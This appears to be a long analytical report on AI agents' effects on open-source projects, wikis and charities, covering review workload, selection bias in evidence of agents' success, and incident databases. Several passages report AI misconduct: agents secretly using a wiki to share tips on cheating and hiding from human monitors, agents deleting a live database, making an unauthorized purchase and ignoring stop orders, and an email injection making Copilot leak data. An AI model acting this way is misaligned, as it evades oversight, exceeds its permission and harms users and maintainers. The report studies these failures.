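Reviewers' workload depends on the quality of submissions as well as their number. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws. According to curl's author, whom Chiang cites, more than 15% of the reports in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. At 15%, reviewers read about seven reports for each real flaw they find, and at 5% they read 20. If curl's reports took as long to read as ImageMagick's, the time needed to find one flaw would rise from between three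 and seven hours to between 10 and 20, even if the total number of reports stayed the same.

Pull requests haven't caused curl the same trouble. Nobody reviews one until it has passed about 200 automated checks, which filter out many of the bad ones. But a person has to work out whether a written report of a supposed vulnerability is true. Most charity work is more like those reports, because no program can test whether a letter to a donor is accurate and kind.

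### How projects limited submissions

On January 31, 2026, curl stopped paying for security reports. Its bounty program had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019 and paid more than $100,000. Curl's author wanted to remove the financial incentive to invent flaws. Researchers can still report real ones by email or through GitHub.

Chiang lists several new controls that GitHub gave maintainers in 2026. By February, a project could turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people it has given direct access to its code. From June 17, maintainers could cap how many pull requests each non-collaborator had open at once. From June 29, they could allow only collaborators to open issues. In October, GitHub let projects automatically exempt users from the cap if their accounts were old enough or if the project had already merged a set number of their pull requests.

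The exemption for past merges applies the proving-ground argument on a small scale by letting contributors with a good record on earlier changes send more. It is cautious, since maintainers can still refuse every new request. The cap does little when many operators each run one agent. An age requirement stops only those with new accounts, and an agent using its owner's long-standing account would pass.

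Chiang mainly objects that these limits reduce the number of submissions without making the remaining ones more trustworthy. They can also shut out useful people. Users who don't program mostly report problems by opening issues, so if a project closes its issues to outsiders, its developers may not hear about faults they never run into themselves.

So far, few large projects have banned AI outright. On November 20, 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed the AI policies of 221 popular or widely used projects, and 24 of them banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or review by a person.

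The ESLint project, which maintains a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, tried to rely on contributors to disclose AI use. From 2022 to 2025 it paid outside contributors $51,180 for useful work, including $24,680 in 2025. It then decided not to pay for AI-generated work, though it still welcomed it. In *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, explains why the project ended the payments on November 13.

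The maintainers were tired of investigating where code came from on top of deciding whether it was any good. The investigating, rather than the money, was the problem. They had asked contributors to disclose AI use, but some didn't, and AI-written code became harder to recognize as models improved. Other people then began to monitor the project's payment reports, accuse contributors of secretly using AI and send Zakas private warnings about particular accounts.

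ESLint's experience suggests that as models improve, any rule that treats people's work and agents' work differently, including Wikipedia's, will take more effort to enforce and lead to more false accusations. A project can avoid this by applying one standard to everyone, but then its volunteers have to review whatever people and agents submit.

### Can AI reviewers share the work?

If agents create too much work for reviewers, other AI systems might do some of the reviewing. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests in AIDev by who had commented on them. The comparison covered 2,456 requests that had comments but no formal approval, dismissal or request for changes, because AI systems were never the only reviewers in the other categories.

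| Who commented | Requests | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| Mostly AI reviewers | 117 | 63.25% | 14.53% | 22.22% |
| Equal numbers of each | 604 | 61.09% | 21.19% | 17.72% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 67.99% | 14.75% | 17.27% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

The gap of 23 percentage points between AI-only and human-only review is too large to be due to chance. Leaving out the open requests narrows it only slightly, to 56% against 76%. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend that people stay involved, but they acknowledge that a correlation like this doesn't establish a cause, so the gap doesn't prove that AI reviewers do a worse job.

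Maintainers choose which requests to comment on, and they are more likely to comment on a change they want. Suppose they merge 80% of the changes they want and 20% of the others, no matter who reviews them. If they want four-fifths of the requests that people comment on and two-fifths of those that only an AI comments on, they will merge 68% of the first group and 44% of the second. The gap in this made-up example is close to the real one, even though the reviewers have no effect on what gets merged.

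Some AI reviewers also comment mainly on code that looks faulty. Of the 98 AI-only requests that projects closed unmerged, 36 had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which posts a warning when it finds a possible vulnerability. Requests with these warnings may be merged less often because their code is worse, in which case a low merge rate could mean that the reviewer was correctly flagging code with real problems.

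Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that unhelpful comments led people to abandon requests. They searched the comments on those 98 requests for words about serious matters, such as crashes, security flaws and poor design. In 59 of the requests, no more than 30% of the comments raised such matters. But they didn't search the comments on merged requests, which may have been just as unhelpful. Earlier research that they cite is better evidence of a weakness in AI reviews. It found that developers acted on 60% of people's comments but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI reviewers' comments.

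A project could test whether AI review changes the outcome by randomly assigning incoming requests to an AI or a human reviewer, then having experts look for errors each one missed. Missed errors would matter more than the merge rate, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a very high merge rate.

### Paid staff as a filter

In another attempt to save maintainers' time, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, ran a pilot in which paid experts checked AI findings before volunteers saw them. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

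A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it, as 商傳媒 reports. They spent about two days on each project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems and included 14 of the fixes in official releases.

If each report takes 30 to 60 minutes to read, as at ImageMagick, the 99 reports take between 50 and 99 hours, spread over six projects. Reading all 2,000 raw findings would have taken the maintainers at least 1,000 hours. The filter spared the volunteers a great deal of work, but Microsoft's and GitHub's employees had to do it instead. A small charity that uses an agent can't expect a software company to provide seven researchers. The six projects weren't typical either, since all of them already received money from a GitHub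 security fund.

After a report has been checked, maintainers still have to fix the flaw. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, because fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. The security company Trail of Bits found much the same in a larger effort across 70 codebases. Its page *Issues found* lists a total of 2,036 reported potential bugs. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes were waiting for a decision. The remaining 1,357 had no fix, though some may have been false alarms.

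### A maintainer who kept up

Agents can also save volunteers time when the volunteers run them. As a student in 2011, Ben Balter wrote a WordPress plugin for managing documents, but he later became less involved. Another volunteer, Neil James, did most of the upkeep, and at one point the plugin went 14 months without a release. In *AI made open source fun again* (2026), Balter describes how agents helped revive it. Balter made seven commits to the plugin in 2023 and four in 2024. Between January and November 7, 2026, it received 756 commits, including 478 from Balter's agents and 138 from James.

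Balter read every change the agents made and says that review takes minutes rather than evenings. That is plausible, because the agents made about 11 commits a week. At an assumed ten minutes each, reading them would take less than two hours a week. More than 2,000 websites use the plugin, including the intranet of the UK's Ministry of Justice.

This is one maintainer's favorable account, and we can't tell from a promise to read everything how many mistakes the reader missed. Balter failed four times before learning to use an agent well, and says that moving fast made the plugin safer, "mostly." Still, Balter's approach is a good example of oversight that a volunteer could sustain.

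Balter was in a much better position to check agents' work than a maintainer who receives a stranger's pull request. Balter knew the code, chose the tasks, benefited from the results and was responsible for checking them. If the agents produced more than Balter could read, Balter could give them less to do. Scott Shambaugh and Wikipedia's editors had no such control over the agents that made work for them.

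## Which deployments are missing from the evidence?

Balter's revived plugin is on record because the work went well and Balter wrote about it. A volunteer whose agent botched a plugin could have deleted the results and told nobody. The cases people see therefore differ systematically from those they don't, a distortion known as a selection effect.

A deployment becomes evidence only if an organization adopts an agent, chooses tasks for it, lets others know that an agent did the work, sees the attempt through and lets someone publish the result. Cases drop out at every step. These losses mostly make agents look more successful than they are. Missing cases where the agent's role was hidden can make agents look less successful than they are, and a collection that accepts only failures always does.

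### Which organizations adopt agents

A success rate's denominator is the total number of attempts. Surveys can at least show how many nonprofits use AI, but results from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to 92%, depending on the question.

The highest adoption figures count any use of AI, so a charity can count as a user if one employee asks a chatbot to shorten a letter. Faunalytics' *Bridging The Gap Between AI Interest And Readiness* summarizes a survey in which 76% of nonprofits used AI, up from 59% in 2024. The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Embrace AI, But Little To Show For It So Far* reports 92% for the 346 organizations in Virtuous' *2026 Nonprofit AI Adoption Report* (2026), a survey about fundraising.

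Deep use of AI is much rarer than experimentation. In a survey reported in *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026), only 4% of 722 respondents said AI was meaningfully integrated into their work. Bhatt, Fakeye and Gopez report that more than 60% of American health nonprofits were experimenting with generative AI, but only 1% had scaled it across the organization. Mansfield (2026) reports that 1.2% of nonprofits used agents for fundraising, so a story about a charity's fundraising agent describes something few nonprofits have tried.

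Those few organizations are probably better equipped than the rest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 key findings from our nonprofit technology survey* reports that organizations spending more than 3% of their budgets on technology were twice as likely to use it in advanced ways. Better-equipped organizations are more likely to have tidy donor records and someone who can fix a broken tool, so their success rate probably overstates what a typical small charity could expect.

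The surveys also miss people. NTEN and Bridgespan asked readers to forward the survey for their *2026 State of Nonprofit AI Adoption and Governance* (2026), which Wong and colleagues used, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Respondents could also skip questions, and only 351 of the 917 answered one about staff time. Of those, 59% in the US and 72% elsewhere said AI had helped. The overall share would be 23% if everyone who skipped the question had seen no benefit, and 85% if they had all benefited.

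Managers may not know about some agents. CIPD, a British professional body for human resources, describes an unnamed membership organization where two-thirds of the staff used generative AI. Some had built their own agents to estimate fees and redirect emails, although the organization had not officially adopted any tools or put anyone in charge of overseeing them. If one of those agents misdirected an email, the employee who built it might be the only person who knew.

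Open source has better data on what share of projects use agents. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) checked 1.86 million public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars and found that 2.18% had used GitHub's cloud agents, which run on GitHub's own computers. The figure leaves out agents that developers run themselves, so total use is higher.

Formal bans can explain little of the gap. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) covered the 2,000 most popular repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organizations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. Only 14.9% of those policies, or about 42, forbade AI-written code. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found 118 policies in 1,000 popular repositories, of which 22% discouraged AI use. A ban can raise the apparent success rate if operators respect it, because a strict project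 drops out of the data, or lower the rate if they ignore it and the project rejects their contributions.

### Which tasks they hand over

People tend to give agents work that they expect to go well. More than half of respondents in Wong and colleagues' survey used AI to summarize documents, do research and support administrative work. Employees at the organization that CIPD studied ruled out some uses they considered too risky because of bias or mistakes. HSF, an American nonprofit that supports students and their parents, has agents write prototypes, which software engineers check and secure.

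These are sensible choices, but they mean an agent's record covers only the tasks people trusted it with. At HSF, a good record would give some evidence about the agent's work on prototypes, but very little about whether it could secure a system holding students' documents.

The choice of tasks can also lower the success rate. Developers may give an agent chores that nobody wants, or tasks they consider too unlikely to succeed to spend their own time on. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), which examines pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work, includes one that someone opened to try out AI tools on another team's project. That pull request is weak evidence of how the agent would do on work the project had asked for.

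Where researchers look also affects which tasks they find. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found that agents detected through pull requests mostly built features, while those detected through commits mostly did maintenance. AIDev's pull requests therefore represent a particular kind of agent work.

### Which agents disclose what they are

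Many agents can work without leaving a recognizable mark. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its line off. In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, the default setting for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases, so a count of Copilot's work could rise or fall after each release even if developers used it as before.

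Khosravani and Mockus combined several methods to find 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. AIDev also missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters they had identified from commits.

Contributors have a reason to hide an agent's role. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. Some maintainers in the "slop" study closed pull requests and gave no reason except that the code looked AI-generated.

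If reviewers are harsher on work they know is an agent's, data on openly labeled agents will understate how often projects accept agents' work in general. Barrak and colleagues' results fit this, since openly labeled agents trailed people by much more than undisclosed ones did. On Wikipedia, editors mostly notice an undisclosed agent when they object to its work. The good edits of undetected agents count as people's, which makes agents look worse, but their mistakes also count as people's, which has the opposite effect.

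Agent work mislabeled as human also makes comparisons between agents and people less accurate. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, or 5.0%. A program trained to recognize agents' writing flagged 10.5%. Mislabeling on that scale would not change most conclusions. If the true acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher for people than for agents, and a tenth of the pull requests labeled human are typical agent work, the measured gap is still 9 points.

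Researchers can't reliably find the hidden agents afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues removed the identifying marks from commits and trained programs to tell agents' work from people's. In the full test, only a third of the commits that the best program flagged were labeled as agents'. This is partly because agents made only 5.9% of the commits. If a detector correctly classifies 89% of agents' commits and 89% of people's, 89% of its flags are right when agents make half the commits, but only about 34% are right when they make 5.9%. With so many human commits, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

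Sometimes nobody can establish whether an agent wrote a contribution. In one case that Horikawa and colleagues describe, a maintainer closed an 8,770-line pull request as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines as they typed. The commits carried no agent's mark, so a dataset that relies on such marks would label them human.

### Which attempts are finished

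Developers can throw away an agent's bad work before anyone else sees it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who installed a tool that records what their coding agents do. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. The agents rewrote some of the rest, but people discarded most of it. A dataset of finished pull requests contains none of this uncommitted code.

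Even SWE-chat probably misses some failures, because developers had to choose to record their work and publish the logs. A language model rated the recorded sessions at an average of 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if the dataset was missing abandoned sessions, and each was scored as zero, the average would fall to 65.9 if they made up 10% of all sessions and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

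Merge rates leave out attempts that developers abandoned before submitting a pull request. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied. If developers had abandoned one attempt in five before submitting (an assumed figure), only 67% of attempts would have ended in a merge.

AgentLogs avoids much of this problem because GitHub displays cloud agents' sessions on public projects whether they succeed or fail. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions, including those that ended in an error. They describe how people started the sessions and which tools the agents used, but they don't give a success rate. Somebody could now calculate one for Copilot, which nearly all the sessions used.

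### Which results are published

Suppose 100 charities try an agent and it succeeds at 60 of them. If they publish half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, readers see 30 successes and four failures. The published success rate is then 88%, while the true rate is 60%.

The published ratio of successes to failures is the true ratio multiplied by how many times as likely a success is to be published as a failure. In the example, the true ratio is 1.5 to 1 and successes are five times as likely to be published, so the published ratio is 7.5 to 1. Nobody knows this multiplier for charities. The same 34 cases would imply a true success rate of 88% if successes and failures were equally likely to be published, but only 27% if successes were 20 times as likely.

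*Choosing Your AI Path* shows how much case studies can differ from surveys. Wong and colleagues report that 4% of respondents considered AI meaningfully integrated, but they also feature several organizations that report large benefits. One is the Akshaya Patra Foundation, which feeds schoolchildren in India. Its technology partner says the foundation recovers 4,403 days of staff time a year.

A log that accepts only failures distorts the evidence in the opposite direction. If a tenth of the 40 failures are reported, the log contains four failures and no successes, and it would contain the same four if the agent had succeeded at 6,000 charities instead of 60. The number of reports can also rise while agents improve. If use grows from 100 deployments to 1,000 and the failure rate falls from 40% to 10%, failures rise from 40 to 100 and reports from four to ten.

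### Why agents do better where they have done well before

Selection can distort results even when researchers have a long list of attempts. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,262 fixes that six agents had proposed for slow software in 582 projects by October 2025. Projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 closed fixes. Another 157 were still open, so the eventual merge rate for all 1,262 could be from 50% to 62%.

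Acceptance depended heavily on the project's history with agents:

| When the agent proposed the fix, the project had... | Closed fixes merged |
|---|---|
| merged 40% or less of agents' earlier requests | 33% |
| merged between 40% and 91% of them | 57% |
| merged more than 91% of them | 84% |
| never received a request from this agent | 37% |
| received requests from this agent but merged none | 31% |
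| merged 1 to 4 of this agent's requests | 51% |
| merged 5 to 19 | 58% |
| merged 20 or more | 70% |

The most encouraging explanation is that developers may have learned what instructions an agent needs, so that its twenty-first request was better than its first. But the study compares fixes across projects and doesn't track whether each project's rate rose, so the same pattern could appear without any learning. Suppose half of all projects always merge 80% of an agent's requests and the other half always merge 30%. The average for a first request is 55%. After 25 requests each, the lenient projects have merged about 20 and the strict ones only seven or eight. Projects with 20 merges are then nearly all lenient, and they accept about 80% of the next requests.

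Project culture would produce that pattern. Some projects welcome agents or merge small changes readily, so their past decisions predict their next ones. The link between a project's past merge rate and whether it accepted a new fix remained strong after the researchers adjusted for which agent wrote the fix, its size and several features of its content. This makes it unlikely that the link arose because better agents went to friendlier projects.

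Experienced users may also give an agent only the problems it handles well. The researchers found no link between acceptance and the cause of the slowness, which is some evidence against this. But their categories were broad and might not show whether a developer had reserved the simplest problems for the agent. The fixes themselves did seem to matter. An AI judge compared pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, by the same agent in the same project. Without knowing the outcomes, it preferred the merged fix in 33 of 40 pairs. Some of the merged fixes may have looked better because reviewers had already asked for improvements.

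**Lenient review** is the most worrying explanation, because it would mean that a good record partly reflects a lack of checking. People who ran agents under their own accounts merged 306 of the fixes themselves. They merged 209 of those within an hour, and 97% of these quick merges had no written comment from a person. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio display library, took four minutes to merge a Codex fix that was meant to save data so the program wouldn't have to recompute it. The merge added to Codex's record, but the program kept recomputing the data when it drew from decoded audio, because the code never set a value it needed to recognize the saved data.

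Few people checked whether the fixes made anything faster. A measurement came with 15% of the merged fixes and 20% of the rejected ones, and 11% of all fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the discussions of rejected fixes.

The researchers therefore ran some of the code themselves. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered a clear speed gain that matched any figure the agent had claimed, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen also changed the program's behavior in ways the description didn't mention. Of 23 rejected fixes, six achieved at least half of the claimed gain, or at least 20% where the agent gave no figure. Comparing the two groups can't show whether maintainers chose well, because the researchers selected and tested them differently. Still, the tests show that a merge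 is weak evidence that a fix works. GitHub relies on the same kind of record when it lets a project exempt contributors with enough past merges from its limits.

The study can't separate the four explanations, but the evidence fits culture and lenient review at least as well as learning, and neither requires the agents' work to have improved. Operators would probably see a rate below 70% at a new project.

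### What weighting and matching can correct

Weighting can correct for an unusual mix of tasks, as long as every kind of task appears in the data. Suppose an agent gets 95% of shift reminders and 60% of grant reports right, and a charity gives it 90 reminders and ten reports. Its overall success rate is 91.5%, but a charity with equal numbers of each should expect 77.5%. If the first charity had never let the agent write a grant report, weighting couldn't show how well it would have done. Similarly, researchers can give small charities more weight in a survey, but they can't adjust for charities' enthusiasm for AI if nobody measured it.

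Comparing contributions within the same project can remove the effect of differences between projects. Barrak and colleagues' silent agents appeared to do better than people overall but did worse than people within the same repositories. *Merged, Not Measured* compares merged and rejected fixes within 74 projects that had some of each. The merged fixes tended to delete a larger share of the lines they changed, so which project received a fix doesn't fully explain that difference. This comparison leaves out projects that accepted all or none of the fixes. To separate learning from culture, researchers would need to follow the same projects and users over time, including those that stop using the agent.

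Researchers can miss fewer unfinished attempts by recording every session from the start, and they can find more undisclosed agents by searching for several kinds of marks that agents leave, though the count will still be a minimum. Neither method can recover attempts that left no trace. Unpublished charity pilots are harder to count because nobody has a list of the charities that tried an agent. Funders and software companies could provide a count by announcing how many charities had started using an agent and reporting a year later how many still used it.

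## How are agent failures reported, and what can the logs show?

A failure reaches a public incident log only if somebody notices it, works out that an agent was involved and publishes an account that a curator accepts. The existing logs are good evidence that certain kinds of failure happen, but they can't show how often agents fail, because nobody logs the tasks that went well.

### From event to record

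Many of the known agent cases come from two general logs, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. In June 2026, AIID had 1,505 records and AIAAIC had 2,249, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh reached AIID unusually easily, because Shambaugh saw it, already believed the account was an agent, and described the attack on his own blog. AIID then created incident 1373 and attached his post as a report. In AIID, an incident is the editors' short summary of an event and a report is a source document, so one incident can have many reports; incident 1373 has six.

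*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a source to describe a specific event, identify an AI system and show that the system helped cause actual or narrowly avoided harm. The system does not count as a cause if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Editors need adequate evidence, but they record allegations without ruling on them, so the title of incident 1373 includes the word "allegedly."

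Atherton and McGregor count narrowly avoided harm as near harm only if something outside the system prevented it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. They also exclude ordinary inconvenience and most errors that stay in testing or private drafts.

Under these rules, many of the errors volunteers catch would probably never be logged. When a maintainer rejects a faulty pull request, the bug harms nobody, and the time spent reviewing the code may count as ordinary inconvenience. AIID can therefore show that oversight sometimes fails, but not what share of errors it catches.

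Other logs have different criteria for inclusion. The OECD's monitor uses software to label news stories. Its entry *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026) covers the maintainers of Godot, a free game engine, who reported exhaustion after a surge of low-quality AI-written code. The software classed this as direct harm, but an AIID editor might have rejected the story as a general trend with no specific event. Totals from the two logs therefore aren't comparable.

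### Public records and private ones

Wikis and open-source projects publish their edit histories and review discussions by default, so a stranger can find an agent's mistake years later. Most companies keep their internal records private, and so do hospitals, because their records contain patients' medical details. Outsiders usually learn of an agent's failure in a company or hospital only if the organization, someone the agent harmed, a court or a regulator makes it public. So even if agents failed equally often in open-source projects and hospitals, the logs would probably contain more of the open-source failures. Charities are more like hospitals, because an agent's emails to donors aren't public either.

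Agents' misbehavior can go unnoticed even when the record of it is public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board. In more than 15,000 edits, they shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behavior from human monitors. Roughly half of the accounts' names referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but Fortune's story, based on a report by independent researchers, didn't appear until September. The edit history let outsiders reconstruct what had happened, which would have been much harder inside a company's private network.

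### The Agent Incident Registry

The most detailed log of agents' failures, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), contains 487 records disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, news stories and court records. They found 602 candidates and removed 115 by merging duplicates.

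Anyone can submit a case through Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the catalog's website, but a curator must retrieve at least one source and copy a sentence from it that supports the record. This confirms that the claim appears in a source but doesn't verify the claim itself. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry separates realized harm, which a real party suffered, from a demonstrated weakness. When a coding agent deleted a company's live database, the harm was realized. When researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, the weakness was only demonstrated, because nobody had documented any harm to a customer. Each record also has one of four classes, depending on how the event came to light:

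| Class | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (somebody attacked or tried to attack a real target) | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure (no adversary triggered it) | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure (somebody reported a weakness in a product) | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) |

Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. That share depends on which incidents and demonstrations get published. If researchers published another 100 demonstrations that hurt nobody, it would fall to 19% (81 of 436), though agents would be no safer. Removing the 75 records from the registry's largest source, an independent research site, raises the share to 31%, because none of them involved realized harm. The registry also doesn't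 count agents' tasks, so it can't show how often agents do harm; the 81 cases could have come from a million tasks or ten billion.

The 92 safety failures are the most relevant to volunteer settings, where an agent can do damage without anyone attacking it. Of these, 44 involve physical machines that don't use generative AI, and in another ten the AI system didn't take the harmful action itself. In the remaining 38, a generative agent acted, and harm occurred in 34 of them. The full set of 92 includes destructive commands and the publication of things nobody had asked for.

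Some security tests leave out this kind of failure. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker has hidden an instruction in material the agent reads. An agent could pass every case and still delete the wrong files when no one is attacking it. A hospital could use the registry to find failures that its own tests don't cover.

### Does more autonomy lead to more harm?

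In the registry, the share of records with realized harm rises steeply with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Dividing the same 336 records by how they came to light explains most of the difference:

| Autonomy | All records with harm | Attacks and safety failures with harm | Disclosures and demonstrations with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
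| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most records of attacks and safety failures involve harm, while hardly any records of disclosures and demonstrations do. Assistants look safer overall than fully autonomous systems mainly because 76 of their 83 records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of 59 for fully autonomous systems. The apparent link between autonomy and harm is therefore confounded by how each case came to light.

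This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. Fully autonomous agents may have more attacks and safety failures on record because they cause more of them, in which case comparing only within each class would hide that effect. To find out, researchers would need to know how many agents of each kind people run and how much work those agents do. The registry doesn't have this information, and some of its groups are tiny, with only two attacks or safety failures among agents that need approval.

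### Twelve kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues used incidents from AIID and AIAAIC to study what had gone wrong between AI systems and the people around them. They searched for known agent products, the tag "agentic," and titles containing "agent" or "bot," then checked each case against its sources, which left 695 incidents. To see what the search had missed, they checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it hadn't picked up, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or about a quarter of those that belonged in the study.

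Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They coded an incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each step, and as high autonomy if the system made and acted on decisions itself. By this standard, 453 incidents were low autonomy and 242 were high. The researchers then grouped the failures into 12 modes. One incident can involve several:

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
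|---|---|---|
| Unclear role: people don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it is acting | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility: people can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: people can't easily pause or redirect it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation: it does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
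| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention: people see the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention: attempts to stop it don't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the damage | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioral drift: its behavior moves away from its role over time | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority: old permissions carry over into new tasks | 16 | 28 |
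| Unhealthy dependency: people rely on it too much | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy. This is encouraging if we hope to learn about more independent systems from simpler ones, but it partly reflects how the researchers developed the list. They built it from mostly low-autonomy incidents, and categories such as "does more than the user asked" are so broad that it would be surprising if high-autonomy agents never fit them.

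Failures within one mode can also differ greatly. A voice assistant that plays loud music at 2 a.m. and a coding agent that ignores an order to stop making changes both count as insufficient control. "No timely intervention" appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. This difference is plausible because an agent that acts on its own can finish before anyone reacts. However, the high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so newer products may explain some of it. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from differences in the counts.

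### Autonomy is not the same as stakes

An AI system can have high autonomy in a low-stakes task, as when an agent sends shift reminders without approval, or low autonomy in a high-stakes one, as when a chatbot suggests a drug dose for a nurse to enter. Among the incidents, a high-autonomy, low-stakes example is an OpenAI agent that a journalist had asked to find cheap eggs, which bought a dozen for about $31 without permission. In a low-autonomy, high-stakes example, a chatbot told a cognitively impaired man of 76 that it was real and gave him an address, and he died trying to get there.

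Finding the same failure modes at both levels of autonomy therefore doesn't show that evidence from low-stakes work applies to high-stakes work. To test whether it does, researchers would need to compare incidents by how severe and reversible the consequences were and how many people they affected.

Incident logs often omit details about how the agent was supervised and what harm followed. According to Wang and colleagues, neither AIID nor AIAAIC records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve a step, or whether the outcome could be undone. They also say neither records who bore the harm, but AIID does have a field for harmed parties. The Agent Incident Registry has fields for more details than its sources provide. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether a safeguard worked, and information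 on whether the damage was reversible was too sparse for Kumar and colleagues to analyze.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of a later catch is marked. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the total number of events from two logs that record some of the same ones.

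Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AIID records that had "agent" in their titles, and found that six incidents were in both. They used this only to show that neither log was enough on its own, but the numbers also allow a rough estimate of the total. AIID contained six of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it also contained 30% of all such incidents, its 16 records would imply a total of about 53:

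20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53

Together, the two logs contain 30 different incidents (20 + 16 − 6), so about 23 would be missing from both. With numbers this small, a single match changes the estimate a lot. It would be 64 with five shared incidents and 46 with seven.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the logs as independent, meaning that being in one log doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. But both logs rely on published reports, so a famous incident is likely to be in both and an obscure one may be in neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 200 incidents, 20 famous and 180 obscure. If each log included half of the famous ones and 5% of the obscure ones, it would contain 19 incidents, and the two logs would share about 5.5. The formula would give a total of about 66, a third of the true number.

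Missed matches instead make the estimate too high, because records that describe the same event in different words are counted as separate events and the overlap looks too small. Wang and colleagues found only 29 duplicates in their full set of 979 candidate records. Applying the same formula to that set gives more than 7,000 incidents, over seven times as many as the researchers had found. The smaller check gives less than twice as many. The searches may also have found an event in one log but missed its record in the other, which would lower the overlap further.

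Neither estimate covers unpublished failures, because they could not have entered either log. This is another reason to think 53 is too low, even as a count of only the incidents that a curator would give a title containing "agent."

### How many records come from volunteer settings?

AIID and the Agent Incident Registry have no field for volunteer settings, so counting such cases requires a rule. A reasonable rule is to include a record if an agent's action harmed volunteers, or harmed a charity, open-source project, wiki or community group where unpaid people do much of the work.

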